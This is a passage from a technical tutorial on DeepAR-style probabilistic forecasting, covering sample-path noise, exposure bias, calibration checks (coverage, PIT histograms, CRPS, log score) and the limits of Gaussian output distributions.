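| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

For a product with a forecast standard deviation of 20 umbrellas, the default of 100 paths gives a standard error of 3.4 umbrellas for the estimated 0.9 quantile and roughly 7.5 for the 0.99 quantile. The latter is approximate because the 0.99 quantile of 100 draws is close to the largest draw. Reducing it to 2 umbrellas would take about 1,400 paths, or more if the forecast is heavy-tailed.

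Sampling noise also affects benchmark scores. If the model is correct, a quantile estimate that is too high or too low has a higher expected loss than the model's exact quantile, so using too few paths makes a good model look worse. AWS warns that scores from fewer samples are typically worse and more uncertain, and suggests raising SageMaker's default of 100 test samples for high quantiles such as 0.95. More paths bring the estimate closer to the model's own quantile, but they don't correct a wrong model.

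With a Gaussian output, a one-step-ahead forecast requires no sampling, because the 0.9 quantile is $\mu + 1.28\sigma$. Forecasts further ahead require sampled paths, but a forecaster who needs only a single week can reduce the noise by storing the mean and standard deviation that the network predicted for that week on each path. Averaging the 100 Gaussian densities gives a smoother estimate than sorting 100 single draws from them.

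### Why Gaussian steps can produce a non-Gaussian forecast

A forecast for two steps ahead averages over all the values the first step might take, and an average of different bell curves is usually not a bell curve.

Take a series in which large moves tend to follow large moves. The first future value is standard normal, and the second is Gaussian with a variance that depends on the first:

$$Z_1 \sim N(0,1), \qquad Z_2 \mid Z_1 \sim N\big(0,\; 0.5 + 0.5\,Z_1^2\big).$$

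Averaged over $Z_1$, the variance of $Z_2$ is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, the same as that of $Z_1$. Kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for every Gaussian. The fourth moment of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$ is $3v^2$, and $E[Z_1^4] = 3$, so

$$E[Z_2^4] = 3\,E\big[(0.5+0.5Z_1^2)^2\big] = 3\,(0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 4.5.$$

The two-step forecast has a kurtosis of 4.5, although both steps are exactly Gaussian. If the same rule continues, the kurtosis is 5.6 at the third step and approaches 9 further out. The second value lies more than three standard deviations from zero about 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. A Gaussian with the correct variance would be too wide at the 0.9 quantile (1.28 instead of 1.20) and too narrow at the 0.99 quantile (2.33 instead of 2.53).

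A nonlinear mean has a similar effect. Suppose a new toy averages 150 sales next week if it sells more than 100 this week, and 50 otherwise. Once this week's sales are known, the forecast for next week is Gaussian, but a forecast for next week made before then has two peaks if the spread around each mean is small.

The forecast stays Gaussian if each step's mean is a linear function of the earlier values and its variance doesn't depend on them. With $Z_t = a + bZ_{t-1} + \sigma\varepsilon_t$ and independent standard normal $\varepsilon_t$, the value two steps ahead is a constant plus $b\sigma\varepsilon_1 + \sigma\varepsilon_2$. This is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2(1+b^2)$, because a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* works through the case $a=0$, $b=1$, a random walk, where the variance $h$ steps ahead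 is $h\sigma^2$. The standard deviation may vary with the calendar or other known covariates, because these are the same on every path.

An LSTM network is nonlinear and normally lets the standard deviation depend on past values, so forecasts several steps ahead are usually not exactly Gaussian. Reporting the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the sampled paths as a 95% interval assumes that they are, which is not part of the model. Taking quantiles from the paths avoids this assumption. But sampling can't correct a badly chosen output distribution, because wrong values from the first draw affect all the later ones.

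### Training on true values, forecasting from sampled ones

Training on true previous values is called teacher forcing. Researchers in text generation had found that switching to the model's own samples at prediction time can make results worse, because a model trained only on true values may handle its own output badly. This problem is usually called exposure bias.

Teacher forcing is nevertheless the right objective for learning whole paths. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the future and $q$ the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$, splits into one term per step:

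$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{1:h})\,\|\,q(z_{1:h})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{h} E_{p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t\mid z_{<t})\,\|\,q(z_t\mid z_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The averages on the right are over true histories, which teacher forcing supplies. If the network learned every one-step distribution perfectly, its sample paths would follow the true distribution. A drawn value can differ from what later happens without being an error, because the spread of the draws is the forecast. Errors build up only if the one-step distributions are wrong.

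Small errors can grow considerably, however. Suppose the true series follows $z_t = 0.9z_{t-1}$ plus noise with variance 1, and the network has learned 0.95 instead of 0.9. This raises the average training loss by only 0.007. But far into the future, the true standard deviation is 2.3 and the model's is 3.2, so its intervals are 40% too wide. The errors can be worse if paths reach values unlike any in the training data. Suppose this happens with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step and makes the rest of the path useless. The average number of useless steps then grows roughly with the square of the path's length, from 0.08 for a 40-step path to about 8 for a 400-step path.

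Salinas and colleagues did not see the mismatch harm their forecasts. They also tried scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true inputs with the model's own draws during training, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Scheduled sampling has a drawback for noisy series. Suppose sales were 120 yesterday and 121 today, and the 120 is replaced with a draw of 95. The network is then trained on 95 followed by 121, although a real fall to 95 would probably have been followed by another low day. After enough such pairs, the network learns to give the previous value too little weight.

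Later results are mixed as well. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, compared scheduled sampling with teacher forcing on three datasets, using networks that feed back point forecasts. Scheduled sampling cut the squared error by 3 to 11% on one dataset, raised it by 4 to 7% on another, and made little difference on weather data. They also show that the same input can require different predictions depending on whether its values were observed or generated, and they tried giving the network this information. On the dataset where scheduled sampling had raised the error, this brought it 4 to 14% below that of teacher forcing, though results varied widely between runs. On the weather data it did badly at short horizons.

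Jeon and Seong (2022), in *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting*, trained a version of DeepAR on sampled past values instead of the actual ones. They came third in the accuracy contest of the M5 sales-forecasting competition. Sampled inputs therefore don't prevent good forecasts of irregular sales, but the entry combined several models, so the result can't be credited to the inputs alone.

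Bergsma, Zeyl and Guo (2023) argue in *SutraNets* that teacher forcing can also lead a network to neglect useful inputs. If the true value from five minutes ago is always available in training, it predicts the next value so well that the network learns to make little use of the value from the same time yesterday. In forecasting, the recent value is only a sample from the model, and the neglected input would have helped. Their method splits a series into, say, six interleaved series, each holding every sixth value, and forecasts these with separate recurrent networks that receive one another's values. Some versions must predict six steps ahead without the values in between.

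Across six datasets, the two best versions had an average error about 15% below that of the best competing method. One version draws values in the ordinary order, so it keeps the mismatch between training and forecasting, but it shortens the span over which the networks must carry information. On five-minute cloud-computing data, this version did not help: its error was 3.3%, against 3.2% for a standard network. The version designed to reduce the mismatch had an error of 2.3%. Adding values from the same time on earlier days to the standard network's inputs reduced its error to 2.7%. On road traffic data, the ordinary-order version achieved almost all of the improvement, so memory was the main problem there.

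The standard network in these tests had a single layer. With two wider layers, its error on traffic fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, close to the 14.2% of the best split version of that size. DeepAR usually has two or three layers, so the 15% figure probably overstates what it would gain. Bergsma and colleagues also found that the gap on electricity and traffic data was already large in the first 24 hours, which error accumulating over a long path cannot explain.

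Together, these results suggest that the mismatch matters most for long forecasts of finely spaced data, where neighbouring values are nearly the same. That fits AWS's advice against horizons above 400 steps. A one-week forecast takes 2,016 successive draws with five-minute data and 168 with hourly data.

### Forecasting all horizons at once

A direct forecaster reads the history once and outputs a forecast for every future step, without feeding any forecast back in as an input. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) describes such a model, built at Amazon in the same year as DeepAR. An LSTM summarises the past, and two further networks combine the summary with known future inputs, such as promotions, to output several quantiles for each week. Outputting quantiles, which is a separate choice from forecasting directly, also removes the need to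 choose an output distribution such as the Gaussian.

Wen and colleagues tested the model on weekly demand for about 60,000 Amazon products, up to 52 weeks ahead. It was more accurate at all horizons than a step-by-step network with a log-Gaussian output. They expected this advantage to grow at long horizons, but it did not. The step-by-step network fed back its predicted means instead of random draws, so the experiment did not test DeepAR's sampling.

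The same caution applies to much of the literature on error accumulation. The step-by-step models in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (Huang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) also output a single value and feed it back. Huang and colleagues note that such a model learns the conditional mean and so generates too little variation, but that this does not rule out step-by-step models that draw from a distribution. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that errors grow with the number of steps, compared with a model that receives the true value at each step. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the true values contain information that no forecaster could have had in advance. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* found that errors also grew with the horizon for PatchTST, a direct forecaster,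 on recordings of mouse brain activity.

Studies comparing the two strategies disagree. *The Power of Architecture* (2025) found direct forecasting significantly more accurate for transformers on long horizons, and attributes the difference to error accumulation and exposure bias. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that step-by-step forecasting had the lower average test error over 50 repetitions with simple feedforward networks on the ETTm1 dataset, though its error varied more between runs. Neither strategy is better in general, so it makes sense to try both when the horizon is long.

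Direct forecasting does not produce sample paths. Wen and colleagues did not model the joint distribution across horizons, so their network can give the 0.9 quantile for each of nine weeks but not for the total. This doesn't matter to a shop that makes a separate decision for each week. A shop that needs the total can train a direct model on nine-week totals, but it has to train another if the supplier's lead time changes to ten weeks. With DeepAR, the same ten-week sample paths can be used for both totals.

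## Testing whether the output distribution fits

Sample paths can only be as good as the one-step distributions they are drawn from, so a forecaster should test those distributions before relying on totals or distant quantiles. The tests require data from after the training period.

### Why the test uses one-step forecasts

The forecaster runs the trained network over the held-out period, feeding in the true previous value at each step, and compares each predicted distribution with the actual value. If a package returns only sample paths, the forecaster can request a one-step forecast, add the next true value to the history, and repeat.

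Errors in longer forecasts can have several causes. Even if each step is exactly Gaussian, the two-step forecast can be heavy-tailed, so comparing two-step outcomes with a bell curve could make a correct model look wrong. If the intervals for week nine are too narrow, the output distribution may have the wrong shape, the errors may be correlated from week to week, or the network may predict poorly when given its own samples as input. Checking the forecast at the horizon that matters for the decision is still worthwhile, but it can't show which of these problems is the cause.

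### Coverage at several levels

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval. For $n$ forecasts with lower limits $a_t$ and upper limits $b_t$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{a_t\le z_t\le b_t\},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A Gaussian's 95% interval is $\mu\pm1.96\sigma$ and its 50% interval is $\mu\pm0.674\sigma$.

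A single level can be badly misleading. Suppose the outcomes follow a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, and the network forecasts a Gaussian with exactly the right mean and variance. The probability that an outcome lies within $x$ standard deviations of the mean is then

$$P(|\varepsilon|\le x)=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{x}{1+x^2}+\arctan x\right).$$

At $x=1.96$ this gives 95.7%, so the 95% interval looks right. The table shows the other levels and two forecasts with the right shape but the wrong standard deviation or mean.

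| Forecast interval | Student's t outcomes, mean and variance right | Gaussian outcomes, forecast standard deviation 25% too large | Gaussian outcomes, forecast mean off by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.3% | 60.1% | 44.9% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 85.8% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 98.0% |

Compared with the Gaussian, this Student's t puts more outcomes near the centre and more far out, with fewer in between. Outcomes beyond three standard deviations occur 1.4% of the time, five times as often as the Gaussian forecast implies. The two effects cancel at an interval level of about 96.4%, where the Gaussian interval has the right coverage, so 95% is close to the worst level at which to look for this fault. Other faults shift coverage in the same direction at every level, with a forecast that is too wide covering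 too many outcomes and a biased one too few.

It also takes fewer forecasts to detect the problem in the centre of the distribution than in the tails. With $n$ independent outcomes, the standard error of coverage at level $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 3.5 percentage points for the 50% interval and 200 forecasts. The excess of 17 points is nearly five standard errors. The same 200 forecasts would contain only about three outcomes beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.5 expected under the Gaussian.

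Very small test sets provide almost no evidence about whether prediction intervals have the right coverage. Besher and colleagues tested forecasters on the last twelve months of an airline passenger series and described a coverage of 91.67%, or eleven months out of twelve, as near the nominal level. If the months were independent, correctly calibrated 95% intervals would contain all twelve values in 54% of such tests.

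A milder version of the pattern in the table appears in real data. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery evaluated 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead. For an autoregressive model with a Gaussian forecast distribution, the 90% intervals contained 90.4% of the observed speeds, but the 50% intervals contained 55.6%. Heavy tails would explain this, but so would a forecast that adjusts its spread too little between calm and gusty periods.

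A central 90% interval can also contain 90% of outcomes when the forecast is lopsided, even if all the misses lie above the interval. Salinas and colleagues therefore plot one-sided coverage, the share of series whose outcome lies below the predicted $p$ quantile, against $p$. For a calibrated forecast, the plot follows the diagonal.

### The probability integral transform

A histogram can show all levels at once. Let $F_t$ be the forecast's cumulative distribution function, which gives the predicted probability of a value at or below its argument. The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome is

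$$u_t = F_t(z_t).$$

An outcome at the predicted 0.9 quantile has $u_t=0.9$. If the forecast is correct and continuous, $u_t$ is at most $p$ exactly when $z_t$ is at most the predicted $p$ quantile, which happens with probability $p$. The values of $u_t$ therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat.

A hump in the middle of the histogram usually means that the forecast distributions are too wide, and a U shape usually means that they are too narrow. A slope indicates bias, with the bars rising to the right if outcomes tend to exceed the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bars generally adequate.

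For the Student's t example, the choice between 10 and 20 bars matters. With 10 bars, each should hold 10% of the outcomes. From the edge to the centre, they hold 5.7%, 6.4%, 9.5%, 13.0% and 15.5%. This looks like an ordinary hump, and the forecaster might conclude that the standard deviations are too large. With 20 bars, each should hold 5%. The outermost bar on each side holds 3.3%, the next holds 2.4%, and the two in the middle hold 7.9% each. The rise at the edge is the sign of heavy tails, but it takes several thousand outcomes to distinguish it from noise. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, call this shape a butterfly, with a bump in the middle and a wing on each side.

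When the forecast consists of sample paths, the rank of the outcome among the sampled values replaces $F_t(z_t)$. Using 99 paths instead of the default 100 gives 100 possible ranks rather than 101, so the ranks divide evenly into 20 bars.

Counts need a correction. If a correct forecast gives zero sales a probability of 0.7, then $F_t(0)=0.7$ and no PIT value can be lower. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a randomised version for such data,

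$$u_t = F_t(z_t-1)+v_t\,\big[F_t(z_t)-F_t(z_t-1)\big],$$

where $v_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Days without sales then spread evenly between 0 and 0.7. The same paper advises against relying on formal tests of uniformity, because they reject forecasts for trivial deviations and assume independent errors. Diebold and colleagues add that a rejection gives no hint of what is wrong.

A flat histogram is necessary for a correct forecast but not sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 around a mean $\mu_t$ that was itself standard normal. One forecaster ignored $\mu_t$ and always predicted a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The histogram was flat, and the 50% and 90% intervals covered 51.3% and 90.7% of outcomes. But the 90% intervals were 4.65 wide, compared with 3.29 for a forecaster who knew $\mu_t$. Calibration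 does not measure how much a forecast narrows down the outcome, which forecasters call sharpness.

### Quantile loss

Scores combine calibration and sharpness in one number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe the outcome comes from, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Coverage can't replace such a score, because a forecaster could reach exactly 95% by giving an infinitely wide interval on 19 days out of every 20 and an empty one on the other day. Lower is better for all the scores below, though some authors define scores so that higher is better.

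For a predicted $p$ quantile $q$, the quantile loss is

$$L_p(q,z)=\begin{cases}p\,(z-q) & \text{if } z\ge q,\\ (1-p)\,(q-z) & \text{if } z<q.\end{cases}$$

The expected quantile loss has slope $F(q)-p$, where $F$ is the true distribution function, so it is smallest at the true $p$ quantile. In the umbrella example, compared with perfect foresight, the shop loses 4 euros of profit for every missed sale and 1 euro for every leftover umbrella, which is exactly five times the 0.8 quantile loss.

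The supplement to the DeepAR preprint prints this formula with the weights swapped, so that a forecast above the outcome gets weight $p$ and one below it gets $1-p$. Using that version for the 0.9 quantile would reward forecasts of the 0.1 quantile. The form above is correct, and *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024) also gives it. Salinas and colleagues multiply the loss by 2, sum it over all series and divide by the sum of the outcomes. They call the result the $\rho$-risk, where $\rho$ is the quantile level.

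Quantile loss evaluates a forecast only at the chosen quantile level, and the main comparison in the DeepAR paper uses the 0.5 and 0.9 levels. In the Student's t example, the Gaussian's median is correct, and the expected loss of its 0.9 quantile is only 4.8% above the true quantile's. At the 0.999 level, the Gaussian quantile is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 5.9, and its expected loss is 52% above the true quantile's. Good results at 0.5 and 0.9 are therefore weak evidence of accuracy at a stock level that demand should exceed only one day in a thousand.

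### CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score covers all levels. There are three equivalent ways to write it:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,z)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{z\le x\}\big)^2dx = 2\int_0^1 L_p\big(F^{-1}(p),z\big)\,dp = E|X-z|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. For a point forecast the score reduces to the absolute error, and it is always in the units of the data. A Gaussian forecast has a closed form. With $\omega=(z-\mu)/\sigma$, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the distribution function and density of the standard normal,

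$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[\omega\,\big(2\Phi(\omega)-1\big)+2\varphi(\omega)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

An outcome exactly at the mean costs $0.23\sigma$. The software in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) includes closed forms for other standard distributions.

For sample paths, averages over the draws replace the two expectations. Averaging $|X-X'|$ over all $n^2$ pairs includes $n$ pairs of a draw with itself, which contribute zero. This raises the expected score of a perfect model by a fraction $1/n$, or 1% with 100 paths. Leaving those pairs out of the average removes the bias, which matters when a benchmark compares sampled forecasts with closed-form ones and the models' scores differ by about 1%.

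CRPS is strictly proper, but it is not very sensitive to the shape of the distribution. In the Student's t example, the expected CRPS is 0.490 standard deviations for the Gaussian and 0.477 for the true distribution, a difference of 2.6%. A network with slightly better means but a worse shape could easily get a better CRPS. CRPS for single steps also does not measure dependence between steps, which requires other scores.

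### Log score

The log score is the negative log-likelihood of the outcome, $-\log f(z)$, where $f$ is the forecast density. It is also DeepAR's training loss, although some forecasters train on CRPS instead.

The log score penalizes outcomes far from the mean more heavily than CRPS does. For a Gaussian forecast with variance 1, an outcome six standard deviations from the mean gives a CRPS of about 5.4 and a log score of about 18.9. At twelve standard deviations, the scores are 11.4 and 72.9. CRPS grows linearly with the distance, while the log score grows with its square because the Gaussian density falls as $e^{-\omega^2/2}$. In the Student's t example, outcomes at least six standard deviations from the mean occur about once in 530 steps, whereas the Gaussian forecast implies one in 500 million.

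The log score is therefore more sensitive to the wrong shape. Its expected value is 1.42 for the Gaussian and 1.22 for the true distribution, a gap of about 195 in total log-likelihood over 1,000 steps. But it is also noisy. A single outcome at six standard deviations raises the average over 500 steps by 0.035, and a few such outcomes can determine which of two good models scores better. Gneiting and colleagues regard CRPS as the more robust alternative.

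When every candidate distribution is wrong, CRPS and the log score can rank them differently. Suppose the outcomes again follow the Student's t with variance 1, and one Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.8. The narrower Gaussian has the better expected CRPS, 0.480 against 0.490, because it matches the centre more closely. But it has the worse log score, 1.48 against 1.42, because it gives outliers a lower density. Diebold and colleagues show that the correct distribution is best for every user but that no ranking of two incorrect ones suits all users, so such disagreements are unavoidable. For example, a bank that must survive rare losses should not prefer the narrower forecast, though a shop that restocks daily might.

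The log score needs a density, which a set of sample paths does not supply, and it depends on the forecast only through the density at the observed value. Log scores for a Gaussian and a negative binomial are not directly comparable, because the Gaussian assigns densities and the negative binomial assigns probabilities. A Gaussian whose standard deviation has shrunk almost to zero on a run of zeros also scores extremely well there. For a fair comparison on counts, the forecaster can score the probability that the Gaussian gives to the interval from $z-0.5$ to $z+0.5$.

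### Scores that weight the tails

If only extreme outcomes matter, it is tempting to score the forecasts only on extreme days. This rewards exaggeration. Anyone whose forecasts count only on days with more than 200 sales does best by always predicting more than 200. A proper alternative puts the weight on thresholds or quantile levels and still scores every day. Tyralis and Papacharalampous list two such scores, the threshold-weighted and the quantile-weighted CRPS:

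$$\int w(x)\,\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{z\le x\}\big)^2dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\int_0^1 v(p)\,L_p\big(F^{-1}(p),z\big)\,dp.$$

Setting $w(x)=1$ above some threshold and 0 below it restricts the score to the upper tail.

A tail-weighted score may barely change even when the forecast's tail is badly wrong. In the Student's t example, with the threshold at three standard deviations, the Gaussian's expected score is only about 0.2% worse than the true distribution's. The Gaussian puts the probability of exceeding the threshold at 0.0014, about a fifth of the true 0.0069, but the score uses squared differences between probabilities, which are tiny here. The 52% gap in quantile loss suggests that weighting quantile levels near 0.999 distinguishes the two distributions much better, though the estimate then depends on a handful of days. Counting extreme outcomes is often more informative. In 10,000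 forecasts, the Gaussian predicts 27 outcomes beyond three standard deviations in either direction, while the true distribution would produce about 138.

### Telling a wrong shape from a wrong mean or variance

A bad histogram or score doesn't always mean that the output distribution has the wrong shape. The standardised errors, each error divided by the predicted standard deviation, help to find the cause. If their average is clearly different from 0, the network is biased, and if their standard deviation is clearly different from 1, its predicted spread is wrong. The forecaster can correct both with constants, by shifting the means and multiplying the standard deviations, and then check coverage again. If coverage is now right at every level, the distribution's shape was adequate.

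In the Student's t example, multiplying all the standard deviations by a constant can't correct both the 50% and 95% intervals. Shrinking them by 35% would give the 50% interval the right coverage, but the 95% interval would then cover only 89%.

The mean or variance may also be right on average but wrong at particular times, which no constant correction can fix. The order of the errors reveals this. Diebold and colleagues proved that if every one-step forecast is correct given the true past, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. The next $u_t$ is uniform whatever happened before, so the earlier values contain no information about it. When forecasts are made $k$ steps ahead, neighbouring errors share some of the same shocks, so even perfect forecasts can have PIT values that are correlated up to $k-1$ steps apart. For two-step forecasts, Diebold and colleagues suggest testing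 the odd-numbered and even-numbered values separately.

Plotting the autocorrelation of $u_t-\bar u$ and of its square helps find the cause of a misfit, where $u_t$ is the PIT value at time $t$ and $\bar u$ is the average PIT value. Correlation in the values indicates that the forecasts miss some movement in the mean, and correlation in the squares points to missed movement in the variance. One trial of this method used a simulated series with GARCH variance and Student's t errors, with 4,000 values to fit the models and 4,000 to test them.

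| Forecast | PIT histogram | Autocorrelation of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Same standard normal every day | Butterfly | Strong |
| Same distribution every day, estimated from past data | Almost flat | Still present |
| GARCH variance, Gaussian shape | Weaker butterfly | None |
| GARCH variance, Student's t shape | Flat | None |

The constant distribution estimated from past data would have passed a check of the histogram alone, even though it ignored the alternation of calm and turbulent periods. The GARCH model with a Gaussian shape tracked the variance correctly but had the wrong shape. On daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index from 1979 to 1995, the Gaussian GARCH model again left a slight butterfly shape in the histogram, with no sign that it had missed changes in variance. Switching to a Student's t distribution improved the histogram only slightly.

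If DeepAR's squared errors are autocorrelated, that is a reason to try a longer context or better covariates before changing the output head. If they are uncorrelated and the butterfly remains, the shape of the output distribution is more likely to be the problem. Unpredictable changes in variance look exactly like heavy tails, because a Student's t is itself a mixture of Gaussians with randomly varying variances. For example, if errors are large mainly on days when a competitor runs a sale, and sale days follow no pattern, the squared errors won't be autocorrelated. Plotting them against possible covariates may still reveal the cause. If it doesn't, a heavier-tailed output is the right response anyway.

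### Why pooled results can mislead

A global model forecasts thousands of series, and the obvious test pools them all, so faults in different series can cancel. Hamill's forecaster, a simulated example that Gneiting and colleagues also tested, predicts a mean that is half a standard deviation too high in a third of cases and half a standard deviation too low in another third. In the rest, the mean is right but the standard deviation is 30% too large. The pooled PIT histogram is still almost perfectly flat, and the 50% and 90% intervals cover 50.9% and 89.5% of outcomes. If the three groups were toys, clothes and garden tools, a retailer would see excellent calibration overall even though the forecasts for every category were faulty. The scores are worse than those of the ideal forecast, with a log score of 1.52 instead of 1.41 and a CRPS of 0.61 instead of 0.56. But nobody would recognise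 1.52 as poor without the ideal forecast for comparison.

Pooling can also make a correct shape look wrong. Suppose the outcomes of every series are Gaussian, but the standardised errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in half of the series and 1.32 in the other half. The pooled variance is 1. The pooled 50% intervals cover 61% of outcomes, the 95% intervals cover 93%, and outcomes beyond three standard deviations are four times as frequent as forecast. These results closely resemble those in the Student's t example, but the remedy is to correct the spread of each series separately. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* gives a similar warning about U-shaped histograms, which forecasters usually take as a sign of too little spread.

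Large series dominate any pooled score measured in the units of the data. In the earlier example of 990 products averaging 1 unit a day and 10 averaging 1,000, the 10 fast sellers account for 91% of the sales by which the $\rho$-risk divides the total loss. The forecasts for the other 990 products could have entirely the wrong shape and hardly change the result. For continuous forecasts, the log score avoids this dominance by large series, as it does in training.

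The remedy is to repeat the checks within groups, such as product categories, sales volumes, weekdays or levels of predicted standard deviation. For a single series with 52 weekly outcomes, the standard deviation of the standardised errors has a standard error of about 0.1 if the errors are Gaussian. That is precise enough to detect a value of 0.5 or 1.32, but 52 outcomes are too few to judge the tails. Among 100 groups with perfect forecasts, about five will have coverage more than two standard errors from the nominal level by chance. False alarms are more common when series are correlated, because one heatwave can push the sales of 50 drinks out of their intervals on the same day, and these count as far fewer than 50 independent misses.

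## How a Gaussian output fails and when it is good enough

When tests show that a Gaussian output doesn't fit, how much the misfit matters depends on the kind of misfit and how the forecast will be used. In the examples below, the Gaussian has the correct mean and standard deviation, so every error comes from its shape.

### Values that cannot occur

A Gaussian extends without limit in both directions. For a product with mean daily sales of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it puts 25% of the probability below zero.

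Sample paths make this worse, because the network learned from sales of zero or more and now receives, say, $-0.8$ as yesterday's sales. Replacing every negative draw with zero before feeding it back raises the average draw from 1 to 1.23, so expected sales over seven days rise from 7 to 8.6, even before the higher inputs affect later forecasts. Setting only negative seven-day totals to zero raises the average total to just 7.06 if the days are independent, but the network still receives the negative inputs.

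A Gaussian output puts less probability on negative sales as the mean grows relative to the standard deviation. If the mean is two standard deviations above zero, 2.3% of the probability is negative, and at three it is 0.13%. When customers buy independently of one another at a steady rate, the standard deviation of sales is the square root of the mean, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation reaches three at about 9 sales a day. Real sales usually vary more than that, so the average must be higher to reach the same ratio.

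### Skew

Suppose a product's weekly sales follow a gamma distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 50. This distribution covers only positive numbers and has a longer tail on the right.

| Quantile | Gamma demand | Gaussian forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 167 | 164 |
| 0.95 | 194 | 182 |
| 0.99 | 251 | 216 |

A shop that orders the 0.9 quantile would hardly notice the difference, but one that orders the 0.99 quantile would run out in 2.7% of weeks instead of 1%. The central 90% interval contains 92.6% of outcomes, which is close to its target, but 6.8% of outcomes lie above it and only 0.6% below, instead of 5% on each side.

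### Heavy tails

A Gaussian can give outliers a reasonable probability only by widening the forecast for every day. Suppose a series has a standard deviation of 1 on 99% of days and 10 on the other 1%, and the inputs don't indicate which kind of day is coming. The rare days contribute about half of the variance of 1.99, so the fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.41. Its 95% interval then contains 99.4% of outcomes on ordinary days and only 22% on the rare ones.

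### Two regimes

A machine draws about 50 kilowatts when idle and 150 when running, with a standard deviation of 5 in either state. If both states are equally likely, a Gaussian fitted to its power use has mean 100 and standard deviation 50. This Gaussian peaks at 100 and assigns 16% probability to the range from 90 to 110, although the machine's power use is almost never in that range. Its log score is 1.6 worse per observation than that of the true distribution, about eight times the gap in the Student's t example above, but its CRPS is only 14% worse.

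DeepAR receives the previous value, which usually identifies the machine's current state, but a Gaussian can still fit the next value poorly. If a running machine has a 5% chance of stopping in the next hour, the next value has mean 145 and standard deviation 22, more than four times the standard deviation while the machine keeps running. A third of the draws from this Gaussian fall between 65 and 135, and each goes back into a network trained on almost no such values. If the user can supply the production schedule as a covariate, the problem disappears, because power use is Gaussian once the state is known.

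### The gradients of the Gaussian loss

The choice of a Gaussian also affects how the network learns. The loss $L$ in the training example above was the sum of a constant, $\log\sigma$ and $e^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $e = z-\mu$ is the error. Only the last term contains $\mu$, and the derivative of $e^2$ with respect to $\mu$ is $-2e$. With respect to $\sigma$, the second term contributes $1/\sigma$ and the last $-e^2/\sigma^3$. The gradients are therefore

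$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu} = -\frac{e}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{e^2}{\sigma^3} = \frac{\sigma^2-e^2}{\sigma^3}.$$

Gradient descent moves the mean towards the observation. It increases the standard deviation $\sigma$ if the error is larger than $\sigma$ and decreases it if the error is smaller.

An outlier six standard deviations from the predicted mean pulls the mean six times as hard as an observation one standard deviation away. Its gradient with respect to the standard deviation is $-35/\sigma$. An observation exactly at the predicted mean has a gradient of $1/\sigma$, so it takes 35 of these to offset one such outlier.

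Suppose 100 observations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the next observation is 20. The single Gaussian that best fits all 101 has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 2.2, so its 95% interval is more than twice as wide as before. DeepAR shares its weights across series and dates, so one outlier can also widen other forecasts made when the network is in a similar state. A covariate that marks the unusual day, such as a flag for a one-off promotion, lets the network confine the effect to such days.

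### When a wide forecast holds back the mean

The $\sigma^2$ in the gradient for the mean causes the slowdown described earlier, as *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) also points out. Seitzer and colleagues showed how severe it can become by training a network on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network fitted the wave after 100,000 updates with squared error as the loss, but with the Gaussian loss it still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million.

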